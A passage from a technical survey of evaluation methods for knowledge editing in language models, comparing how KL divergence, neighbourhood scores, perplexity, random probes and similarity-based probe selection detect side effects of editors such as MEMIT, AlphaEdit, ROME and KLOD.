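Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on Llama 3, again with 2,000 edits in one batch where the method allows it. The editors were WISE, which uses a side memory; RLEdit, which uses a trained network to produce the weight changes, as MEND does; and MEMIT with seven related methods. The second column shows how often the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one on the edited CounterFact prompt.

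| Editor | CounterFact: edit works | CounterFact: Neighbourhood Score | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 | zsRE: tokens correct | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 87.8 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.2 |
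| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.7 | 0.61 | 44.1 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 0.69 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |

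AlphaEdit and MEMIT differ by only half a point on the Neighbourhood Score, but by KL, AlphaEdit's edits changed the model's output on neighbourhood prompts almost 50 percent more than MEMIT's. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scores higher on the usual measure, but its KL is also higher, and it keeps the top token on 33 percent of the questions, compared with 46 percent for MEMIT. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* later applied the same measures to 200 sampled edits per dataset and reported nearly the same CounterFact figures, 0.43 nats for MEMIT and 0.62 for AlphaEdit.

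This result is awkward for an editor meant to protect existing knowledge. It doesn't overturn the comparison by Fang and colleagues, in which AlphaEdit outperformed MEMIT, because they made their 2,000 edits in sequence. Liu and colleagues used a single batch because errors that build up over a sequence would have confused their analysis. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer AlphaEdit for edits made all at once, though there may well be reason to prefer it for edits made week after week.

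The table supports the Neighbourhood Score more than Liu and colleagues suggest. Excluding WISE, the score and the KL rank the editors in the same order on CounterFact, from RECT down to RLEdit. But the score doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between them. PMET scores less than four points below MEMIT, though its KL is more than two and a half times as high.

The zsRE ranking of the editing methods is badly wrong. AdaEdit and PMET score highest, nearly ten points above the unedited model, even though both changed the top token on about 86 percent of the questions.

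WISE is an exception because it leaves the top token unchanged on 98 percent of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, yet its Neighbourhood Score is six points below the unedited model's. This is possibly because the two measures use different inputs. The model reads only the prompt for the KL, but Liu and colleagues append each candidate answer for the Neighbourhood Score, which may lead WISE to use its side memory.

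Liu and colleagues also asked whether each measure ranks the editors in a similar order on both datasets, on the assumption that an editor's ability to preserve knowledge should not depend much on the dataset. For the usual teacher-forced scores on Llama 3, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings is −0.09, no better than chance. It is 0.75 for KL and 0.97 for top-1 overlap. (Both the −0.09 and the 0.75 seem to include the unedited model as an eleventh entry. Without it they would be about 0.07 and 0.70.)

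The contrast is partly unfair because the usual score is a two-answer comparison on CounterFact but the share of correct tokens on zsRE, and different scoring rules may well produce different rankings. The advantage of the new measures also shrinks on other models, with a $\tau$ of 0.47 for top-1 overlap on GPT-2 XL. A ranking can also be stable without reflecting damage, since a measure of how strongly an editor changes the model would be stable too.

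### When the score is the same for every method

Like KL, the unchanged-prediction rule compares the edited model with the original, but it records only whether the prediction for each prompt changed. *CounterMoral* shows how this can fail. It edits moral judgements, so that GPT-2 XL might, for example, describe neglecting one's duties as a sign of autonomy instead of irresponsibility. Ten neighbouring prompts per edit test whether other actions keep their original judgements. Every method, including ordinary fine-tuning and IKE, got the same perfect score under the unchanged-prediction rule.

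The researchers switched to the average absolute change in the probability of the answer. This separated the methods only slightly, with averages from 0 for SERAC to 0.0027 for IKE, about a quarter of a percentage point. The standard deviation for IKE is 0.02, more than seven times its average, so a few prompts must have changed much more than the rest.

These edits may have been very local, but the measure covers only one answer. If GPT-2 XL initially gave the word "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.001, that probability could fall by at most 0.001, even if the edit reduced it to zero. The researchers call their prompts and method for testing locality limited. Comparing the full distributions would at least have shown whether the probabilities of other words had changed.

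### Does a higher KL mean more damage?

Liu and colleagues judged the measures by how closely they follow MEMIT's protection term, which measures how much an edit changes the edited layer's output on a sample of ordinary text. KL measures the effect of the same change on the model's final output, so the two should rise together. Their agreement shows that KL responds to the size of the change, but not that a user would notice anything wrong. Liu and colleagues concede that the strength of the protection does not determine locality by itself.

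*KLOD* offers a more independent check. It introduces a fine-tuning editor, also called KLOD, which stops training on a new answer once that answer reaches a set probability (85 percent in the main experiments) and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The table shows the paper's results for Llama 3 after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The paper measures KL at the answer positions of prompts about other facts. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, which include mathematics, exam questions and translation. LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are also fine-tuning editors, while UltraEdit calculates its weight changes in one step.

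| Editor | KL (nats) | Predictions unchanged (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 1.13 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| UltraEdit | 4.52 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.81 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| OVERTONE | 9.73 | 1.8 | 42.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 10.14 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| ROME | 13.91 | 1.0 | 17.5 |

KL predicts the loss of general ability well at the extremes but poorly in between. At 13.91 nats, ROME has divided the probability of the model's former answers by about a million, and the model has lost most of its general ability. Between the extremes, UltraEdit and AlphaEdit have almost the same KL, but the model edited with UltraEdit kept its general ability and the one edited with AlphaEdit lost more than half. LocFT-BF has twice AlphaEdit's KL but lowered benchmark scores much less. KL on CounterFact prompts evidently measures damage to facts like those in CounterFact, so other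 abilities need other tests.

There is also some evidence that the distribution matters in itself. When the researchers removed KLOD's penalty on the other tokens, almost all edits still worked, but the share of unchanged predictions on the locality prompts fell from 45 to 9 percent. The penalty applies only to the edit prompts, so keeping the rest of the distribution intact there protected answers elsewhere.

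### Harmless rewording

KL can be as large for a change of wording as for a change of fact. Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" 60 percent of the time and with "the", as in "the city of Paris", 20 percent of the time. If an edit swaps these two probabilities, the KL is 0.44 nats. That is slightly more than in the example where the model came to prefer Vatican, even though the model still puts the tower in Paris.

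Liu and colleagues criticise reference answers for treating "MIT" as wrong when the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Their case is weakened because the KL divergence would also rise if an edit suddenly made the abbreviation more likely. Top-$k$ overlap with a larger $k$ is more tolerant, since both wordings may have been among the likely tokens all along.

*KLOD* also reports what the changed predictions became. On CounterFact, its own editor changed 55 percent of the model's top answers on the locality prompts. Only 12 of those 55 points were switches to the new object, and the other 43 were switches to some other token. On zsRE it changed 13.5 percent of the answers, hardly ever to the new object. The neighbourhood test is designed to detect switches to the new object, so it can miss most of these changes. But the count doesn't separate names like "Vatican" from function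 words like "the", so nobody knows how many of the 43 points are errors.

### One position, averaged over many prompts

Liu and colleagues compare the output distributions only at the end of the prompt. If an edit changes a model's answer from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts General Hospital", the first token is the same, so the KL divergence at that position may be close to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such longer-range effects.

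*KLOD* measured KL at more positions, including those inside the prompt, where the model also predicts each next token. The choice of position can change which editor has the lower KL. On Qwen2.5, UltraEdit had the lower average within the locality prompts (0.19 nats, compared with 0.26 for KLOD), but KLOD had the lower average at the answer positions (1.54 nats, compared with 2.99 for UltraEdit).

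An average can also hide a few very bad cases. A mean of 0.43 nats could come from a mild change on every prompt, or from a change of 8.6 nats on one prompt in twenty and no change on the others. For MEMIT on Llama 3, 23 percent of the top tokens changed, which rules out the second possibility but doesn't show how severe the worst cases were.

The percentiles in *KLOD* suggest that this matters most for the best editors. For LocFT-BF, the median KL within a prompt was 2.3 nats, and the worst 1 percent of prompts exceeded 5.6, a little over twice as much. KLOD's median was 0.06, but its worst 1 percent exceeded 0.5, eight times as much. These figures pool the locality prompts with the edit prompts and their paraphrases. When an editor does little harm to the typical prompt, its mean KL depends more on the few prompts it harms badly, so researchers should report those.

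A few edits may also cause much of the damage. JNO, the editor introduced in *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, checks each planned edit and skips those that look risky. On Llama 3 it skipped between 1 and 2 percent of the edits. Its KL on locality prompts was 0.32 on CounterFact and 0.15 on zsRE, compared with 0.37 and 0.24 for a version that made every edit. Later edits build on earlier ones, so skipping one bad edit may help all those that follow.

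### Editors that barely edit, and the missing threshold

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, WISE has by far the lowest KL on CounterFact, 0.09 nats, but its edits worked only 18.0 percent of the time, and the unedited model already preferred the new object in 7.6 percent of cases. A method that barely edits can still have a high KL. On zsRE, WISE hardly improved on the unedited model's answers to the edited questions, yet its KL was 1.75 nats, three times MEMIT's.

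The remedy is to compare editors at the same success rate. *KLOD* does this once, to test its rule for when to stop training. The researchers adjusted a version with a simpler rule until its edits held on about as many reworded prompts as KLOD's (46 percent against 47). KLOD then left 45 percent of the predictions unchanged, and the simpler version left 38 percent. Without such matching, an editor's results can depend heavily on its settings. When the researchers raised the probability at which KLOD stops training from 85 percent to nearly 100, its success on reworded prompts rose from 47 to 62 percent, and the share of predictions it left unchanged fell from 45 to 19 percent.

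There is no agreed threshold for how much KL is too much. Liu and colleagues don't give one, and values from one set-up do not transfer to another. With the usual protection, 2,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact give a KL of 0.43 nats for Llama 3, 0.81 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen2.5, while the figure for Qwen2.5 on zsRE is 4.8. Small differences mean little even within one paper, since Liu and colleagues report 0.66 nats for MEMIT with Llama 3 on zsRE in one experiment and 0.59 for the same setting in another.

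Researchers could set a threshold by measuring the KL from a change that people already accept, such as storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. An edit that changed the model's output less than that would be hard to object to. For now, a KL of 0.43 can help rank editors on one model and one set of prompts, but a user can't judge from it whether the edited model is still good enough. Researchers can compute KL on any text because it needs no reference answer.

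## Random probes over unrelated text

Random probes are test prompts sampled from broad text, with no chosen relation to the edit. Researchers use neighbourhood and subject-in-context prompts to look for damage where they expect it. Random probes can also reveal damage that nobody expected and help estimate how common it is. How good that estimate is depends on the number of probes and the text they come from.

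### How many probes a test needs

If an edit damages a share $p$ of all unrelated prompts, the chance that none of $n$ independently sampled prompts shows damage is $(1-p)^n$. When none does, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on $p$ is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$ for large $n$.

| Prompts | Chance of missing damage to 1% of prompts | Highest damage rate consistent with no failures |
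|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Ten clean prompts therefore provide very little evidence about a single edit. The formula also assumes that the probes are independent, so a thousand questions written from a few templates provide less evidence than a thousand passages from different documents.

Researchers who use CounterFact make up for the small number of prompts per edit by pooling the results. Ten prompts for each of 2,000 edits give 20,000 results, and if these were independent, the standard error of a score near 79 would be about 0.3 points. That precision applies only to neighbourhood prompts. Pooling also hides the worst edits. If one edit in a thousand made the model fail all ten of that edit's prompts, the average would fall by at most 0.1 points.

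### What the first editors' tests measured

The use of unrelated data is older than the neighbourhood test. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced KE, the older relative of MEND. They edited one model that judged whether claims were true and another that answered zsRE questions, and checked the edited models on held-out data from the same tasks. They reported two scores. Retain accuracy is the share of other predictions that stay the same after the edit, and performance deterioration is the relative fall in the model's accuracy. The results for question answering, in percent, were:

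| Editor | Edits that worked | Predictions unchanged | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.6 | 4.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 80.7 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| KE, trained to keep weight changes small | 99.1 | 46.7 | 9.2 |
| KE, trained to keep outputs similar (KL) | 94.7 | 98.7 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning changed almost a third of the model's answers to unrelated questions but lowered its accuracy by less than a twentieth. Many of the changed answers were presumably wrong both before and after the edit. De Cao and colleagues wanted edits to preserve even wrong answers, because people who deploy a model may already have analysed and tested its predictions.

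In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues trained their editor with a KL penalty on random inputs but reported the damage as drawdown, which is a fall in accuracy or a rise in perplexity on unrelated data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

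On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, MEND raised GPT-J's perplexity by 0.03 and plain fine-tuning raised it by 0.13. For two T5 question-answering models, with 2.8 and 11 billion parameters, none of the four editors lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by more than about 0.1 points.

The same paper contains examples of damage that these averages missed. After a smaller T5 model was edited to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, it also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that their locality examples were not challenging enough to prevent this.

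Later work kept the random questions. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) presents MALMEN, an editor that also uses one unrelated example per edit and a KL penalty in training. Its locality score, though, is the share of unrelated questions on which the model gives the dataset's answer.

### Choosing prompts and choosing a score

Meng and colleagues found in 2022 that random zsRE questions detected little of the damage from plain fine-tuning, and they attributed this to the choice of questions. But the unedited model answered only 24 percent of those questions correctly, and a score that counts correct answers cannot fall on the other 76 percent. The figures from De Cao and colleagues show how much can go unnoticed for this reason. Liu and colleagues later saw the zsRE score rise after edits that had changed most of the model's top tokens.

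Yao and colleagues compared the two datasets under one scoring rule, and their results suggest that damage is more common near the edited fact, so a researcher needs fewer prompts to find it there. Random prompts can also reveal damage, provided there are enough of them and the score compares the edited model with the unedited one.

Perplexity has a milder form of the same problem, because it uses the actual next token as its reference answer. If the test text came from the unedited model, the expected rise in log-perplexity would equal the KL divergence. In text written by people, the edited model may predict some tokens better than before, and these gains can cancel losses elsewhere.

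### Single edits that ruin a model

Broad text readily exposes edits that damage the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit separately in a fresh copy of GPT-J. They then measured perplexity on only 50 sentences, sampled from books, Wikipedia and web pages. A few edits made perplexity extremely high. The 30 models with the highest perplexity also did much worse on three standard benchmarks, and one that they prompted to generate text produced nonsense.

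Fifty sentences are too few to reliably detect damage to 1 percent of prompts, but they are enough to detect a collapsed model, which fails on nearly all text. The small sample made it practical to check every edit, which is the only way to find the rare ones that cause collapse.

The usual locality score can rank a badly damaged model above a less damaged one. In GPT-2 XL, an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, got a perfect locality score. The edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 55 percent on PIQA, a physical reasoning test where guessing scores 50. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto got a locality score of zero, but that model had a perplexity of 68 and scored 71 percent on PIQA.

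Yang and colleagues also found that benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose in three models. They deliberately included models with perplexities up to about 50,000, so the correlation is better evidence about collapse than about small changes. They recommend perplexity for monitoring drastic damage rather than for making fine comparisons.

In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a ROME edit that placed China on the continent of Antarctica raised perplexity about fiftyfold, while edits to facts about Germany and Sri Lanka caused no collapse. Earlier work had linked such collapses to subjects that are a single token at the start of the edit prompt, as "China" was here. ROME's formula divides the weight change by $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, and for China both this divisor and the size of the weight change were about a thousand times outside their normal range.

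Holmov and colleagues report that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and that perplexity reached tens of millions in extreme cases. The mean presumably excludes those cases, since even one would have made it far higher. The median and the worst cases are more informative than average pass rates, which hide a collapsed model, or average perplexities, which a single collapsed model can determine.

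### A protocol that combines several kinds of probe

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used random probes alongside more targeted ones. Their edits suppress memorised text instead of replacing a fact. Given an opening after which the model recites 20 tokens almost word for word, the editor (OVE) changes the output weights of a few neurons so that the model stops doing so. The main experiments covered 634 such passages in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They measured side effects in several ways:

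- **Same-target controls.** From about 30,000 other sentences, they took places where the correct next token was one that the edits had targeted and where the unedited model predicted it correctly. The score is the share of these predictions that become wrong.
- **Random contexts.** They computed the KL divergence at 20 randomly chosen positions for each edit.
- **Text likelihood and tasks.** For 100 of the edits, they measured how well the model predicted 100 Wikipedia passages (WikiText) and answered 200 questions from each of three benchmarks.

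Each edit started from the original weights. The table compares an earlier method, REVS, with OVE limited to at most 5 or 20 weight updates per edit. WikiText changes are converted from log-likelihood to perplexity.

| Editor | Passages still recoverable (%) | Same-target predictions broken (%) | KL on random contexts (thousandths of a nat) | Rise in WikiText perplexity (%) | Largest task change (points) |
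|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, 5 updates | 24.5 | 19.3 | 0.43 | 0.12 | −0.3 |
| OVE, 20 updates | 2.1 | 53.3 | 2.32 | 0.51 | −0.6 |
| REVS | 32.0 | 4.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.2 |

With 20 updates, OVE broke more than half of the same-target predictions, but the broad measures hardly changed. REVS even looks worse on WikiText perplexity than OVE with five updates, although REVS broke only about a fifth as many same-target predictions.

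The same-target figures may be too low for ordinary text, because Hakimi and colleagues kept only the control positions where the unedited model was most confident. The figures also don't apply to ROME or MEMIT, since an edit designed to suppress a token is especially likely to damage that token elsewhere.

On Llama 2, the random contexts were much more revealing. REVS produced an average KL of 1.06 nats, more than doubled WikiText perplexity and lowered accuracy on the three tasks by 4 to 9 points. Some of its settings didn't fit Llama 2's smaller vocabulary, but adjusting them only reduced the KL to 0.69 nats. On the same model, five OVE updates produced a KL of 0.0024 nats and improved WikiText perplexity very slightly. KL and perplexity were measured on different text, so this doesn't prove that gains and losses cancelled, but it shows that a model's output can change while its perplexity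 stays almost the same.

In a final experiment, Hakimi and colleagues made 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights between edits. With five updates per edit, perplexity started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits and 52.9 after 100. The increase after 100 edits depended heavily on their order, and was 1.5, 49.5 and 107.7 in the three orders tested. With 20 updates per edit, the increases were 8, 10 and 747, so the average of 255 is far from all three. A test after 50 edits in a single order could have missed the large increases.

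### MMLU questions and purpose-built prompts

Researchers also use general benchmarks as random probes. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was the usual locality test for unstructured edits, which teach a model a passage of text instead of a triple. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) suspected that MMLU scores could not reveal differences between editing methods.

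For each edit, they added a Wikipedia passage on a related topic that shared none of the edited facts, a random Wikipedia passage, and an unrelated fact from an existing editing dataset. They then compared the model's answers before and after the edit. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on their two datasets, AKEW-Loc and UnKEBench-Loc. UnKE and AnyEdit are editors designed for passages, and the two methods with names ending in "-UKE" are the paper's own fine-tuning methods. Similarity measures how close the new answer is in meaning to the old one, on a scale where 100 is identical.

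| Editor | AKEW-Loc: fall in MMLU accuracy | AKEW-Loc: fall in similarity | UnKEBench-Loc: fall in MMLU accuracy | UnKEBench-Loc: fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 18.0 | 0.2 | 16.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 15.3 |
| FT-UKE | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| ROME | 0.8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE | 1.0 | 22.8 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| UnKE | 1.1 | 22.2 | 0.9 | 17.7 |
| AnyEdit | 1.2 | 20.8 | 1.6 | 13.8 |

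On MMLU, every edited model stayed within two points of the unedited one. On the purpose-built prompts, similarity fell by 14 to 23 points. (The paper's text attributes the largest MMLU fall on AKEW-Loc, 1.17 points, to ROME, but its table gives that figure to AnyEdit.)

Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to both their prompts and their scoring, and the experiment can't separate the two. Two of their three types of prompt are unrelated to the edit by design, so closeness to the edit can't explain the whole difference. The scoring probably explains much of it. An MMLU answer is one of four letters and stays the same through many changes in wording, whereas harmless rephrasing can lower a free-form answer's similarity score.

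It is also unclear which test measures damage more accurately. MMLU and similarity rank the editors in roughly the same order on AKEW-Loc but in nearly opposite orders on UnKEBench-Loc, where AnyEdit is worst on MMLU and best on similarity. A larger range of scores is useful only if the differences reflect damage, and nobody has checked how many of the changed answers were worse.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

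General benchmarks do detect damage that builds up over a sequence of edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) made unstructured edits one after another in Qwen2.5 and tracked accuracy on three language tasks, including judging whether a review is positive or negative. After 100 edits with AnyEdit or RECT, accuracy was close to zero on all three. Guessing would score about 50 percent on a two-way choice, so the models had probably stopped giving either permitted answer.

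*FisherEdit* (2026) measured WikiText perplexity over a sequence of CounterFact edits. Perplexity rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000 with the paper's own editor, and rose more with AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE. AlphaEdit and RECT also lowered scores in programming and graduate-level science.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits with five combinations of editor and model. In three of them, MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while every edit still worked and neighbourhood locality looked normal. The editors included two versions of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. For comparison, Anand also added random noise to the weights, both at the size of the real edits and at higher levels. The results for Qwen2.5 were:

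| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 9.8 |
| Noise of the same size as the edits | 62.5 | 9.9 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.8 | 29.0 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 61.0 | 39.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| Severe noise | 37.3 | 26.0 |

The models edited with Cautious LoRA and AlphaEdit had almost the same perplexity, but the Cautious LoRA model kept all of its MMLU accuracy, while the AlphaEdit model scored no better than guessing. Either measure alone would be misleading about one of the two models.

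Both missed another loss. Anand gave the models retrieved documents, some false or out of date, about facts that had not been edited. The unedited model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, and the model edited with cautious LoRA answered 47 percent. The test included a misleading document for every question, so the loss in ordinary use may be smaller. But even a broad sample can miss damage on the kinds of task it leaves out, and few locality tests include conflicting documents.

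Models collapse at widely varying points. Anand estimated the statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a fifth of the usual amount of text, which may have made them less stable. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that Llama 3 kept its score on XSTest, a test of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits. The losses were largest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

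### Damage that random text dilutes

Random probes work worst when an edit does severe damage in very few places. Suppose one passage in a million mentions Danielle Darrieux and an edit ruins the model's predictions in all of them. A sample of 1,000 passages would have a 0.1 percent chance of including her name, and a researcher would need about three million passages for a 95 percent chance. Averaging the KL divergence doesn't help, because a change of 5 nats in each of those passages and none elsewhere gives a mean of 0.000005 nats.

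That mean doesn't reflect how people will use the model, though it may describe the internet fairly. Someone who corrects a fact about Darrieux probably expects the model to be asked about her.

Dilution can hide damage to whole abilities as well as to single subjects. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) altered selected parts of models' weight matrices, without editing any facts. WikiText perplexity rose by only 0.05 to 0.22, while reasoning scores fell by 2 to 27 points. Most tokens in an encyclopedia article require little reasoning, so a model that has lost much of that ability can still predict them well.

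A researcher can look for damage that depends on the subject's name by putting the name in front of each random probe. Wang and colleagues put the full edited statement before each PIQA question and found damage in GPT-NeoX that the plain questions had barely shown. This method would not have found the Opel errors, because the questions about the F-150 and the Golf never mentioned the Astra. To find those errors, a researcher has to test subjects that resemble the edited one.

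## Choosing probes by wording and by internal similarity

CounterFact chooses similar subjects by shared relation and original object. This method assumes that damage follows the links of a knowledge graph, a human-made network of entities joined by facts. But an editor changes a model's weights, and a model may represent two facts similarly even if no database connects them. Researchers have therefore tried choosing probes by their wording and by the model's internal states.

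### Prompts that share the edit's wording

CounterFact's Neighbourhood Score averages over ten prompts per record, which vary widely in how much of the edit prompt's wording they repeat. In the Darrieux record, "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" differs from the edit prompt only in the name, while "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of" shares almost none of its wording.

Wording affects how close two prompts are in a model's internal states. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) compares each CounterFact edit prompt with a rewording of it and with a prompt about another subject that uses many of the same words. The edit prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own rewording, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". The unrelated prompt was closer in 46 percent of cases in a small T5 model, 11 percent in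 Llama 2 and 10 percent in GPT-2 XL. This is a problem for editors such as GRACE and MELO, which apply a stored edit whenever an input's internal state is close enough to the stored one. If they accept inputs far enough away to include rewordings, they also apply the Pittsburgh edit to the Portsmouth prompt.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether wording also matters when an editor changes the weights. They used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 CounterFact edits one after another in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then asked about the neighbours in two ways. For the similarly worded prompts, they put each neighbour's name into the edit's own template. For the differently worded prompts, a language model rewrote the neighbourhood prompt so that, apart from names, it shared no content words or two-word sequences with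 the edit prompt. For example, "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is" might become "Montesquieu grew up speaking". Both sets test the same facts, so a difference in damage should come from the wording.

They compared the next-token distributions before and after the edits. They also checked whether the edited model's 20, 50 or 100 most probable tokens included any new object the edits inserted for the same relation. All figures are percentages.

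| Measure | Edit's wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Top token changed | 56.6 | 49.3 |
| Probability moved between tokens (top 50) | 56.5 | 49.9 |
| New object in top 20 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| New object in top 50 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| New object in top 100 | 14.2 | 7.2 |

Shared wording made damage only slightly more common. The top token changed on about half of the prompts with different wording, and the rate was 7 percentage points higher for prompts with similar wording. A test that used only one kind of wording would have found most of this damage.

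The new objects appeared twice as often in the top 50 and top 100 when the prompt used the edit's wording, but there was almost no difference in the top 20, and tokens ranked below that rarely appear in the output. The researchers also give no figure for the unedited model. Even without an edit, a template such as "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is" may bring more names of languages into the top 50 than a rewritten sentence does. The rates are also puzzlingly low. If the researchers counted every new object for the relation, "English" or "Italian" should be among the top 50 tokens for almost any prompt about a native language. They may have used a narrower set of tokens than their definition suggests.

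Rizwan and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely test interventions on similarly worded prompts. That seems sensible and takes little effort, since researchers only need to put another name into the edit prompt. But the evidence for weight-changing editors comes from one editor on one model, after enough edits to change half of the model's answers.

### Ripple effects in hidden space

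One can treat each of a model's internal states as a point in a space and measure which points are close together. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the term "ripple effect in hidden space" for damage that reaches a fact because its representation is close to that of the edited fact, whether or not a knowledge graph connects the two. Their method for detecting it, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), has five steps:

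1. Extract a connected part of a large knowledge graph. They used 30,319 triples about 10,571 entities.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4o) turn the triples into prompts.
3. Choose some triples to edit, and replace each object with another that suits the relation.
4. Embed every triple with the unedited model, and select those whose similarity to the edited triple exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
5. Measure the model's perplexity on the selected triples before and after the edit, and average the change.

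With $S$ for all the triples and $e$ for the edited one, the selected set and the score are

$$S_e = \{x \in S : \mathrm{sim}(f_\theta(e), f_\theta(x)) > \tau\}, \qquad R(e) = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{x \in S_e}\big(\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta_e}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(x)\big)$$

To see whether this selection is better than following the knowledge graph, Wang and colleagues built a second graph that links triples with similar embeddings. In each graph, they compared the edit's direct neighbours with triples with no path to it. The table shows the change in GPT-2 XL's perplexity after a single edit.

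| Editor | Knowledge graph: neighbours | Knowledge graph: unconnected | Similarity graph: neighbours | Similarity graph: unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| FT-L | −2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| MEND | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| ROME | −2.2 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.3 | −4.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

(The MEMIT row uses the paper's appendix, because its main table seems to have shifted these figures by one column.)

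With four of the five editors, perplexity rose more on facts that had no path to the edit in the knowledge graph than on its direct neighbours. If damage followed the knowledge graph, the direct neighbours should have been hit harder. In the similarity graph, the direct neighbours did worse than the unconnected facts with every editor.

The pattern mostly disappears after many edits. After 200 edits to closely linked facts, similar facts did worse than unconnected ones only with MEMIT. With ROME and MEND, perplexity had risen by about 170 or more on every group of facts, a collapse that can be found without well-chosen probes.

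Even the single-edit results are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues don't say how many edits each figure averages or how much the results varied. Their main result is that GIE detects 90 percent of the overall ripple effect with 10 percent of the computation the knowledge-graph method needs. This seems to come from adding up perplexity changes across editors. If so, the collapsed models would account for most of the total, and when a model fails everywhere, almost any tenth of the facts will show about the same average damage.

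In a more convincing experiment, Wang and colleagues made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and, after each one, linked the edited entity to the entities it had affected most. They then counted how many links differed between this damage network and each of the two graphs, the similarity graph and the knowledge graph. As they added links, the difference from the similarity graph shrank and the difference from the knowledge graph grew. If every link counts equally, the difference can shrink only when more than half of the new links are already in the graph. So probably most of the worst damage was to entities linked to the edited one in the similarity graph, and less than half of it was to entities linked to it in the knowledge graph. The match was still far from complete, because the damage was spread more evenly across entities than would be expected from either graph.

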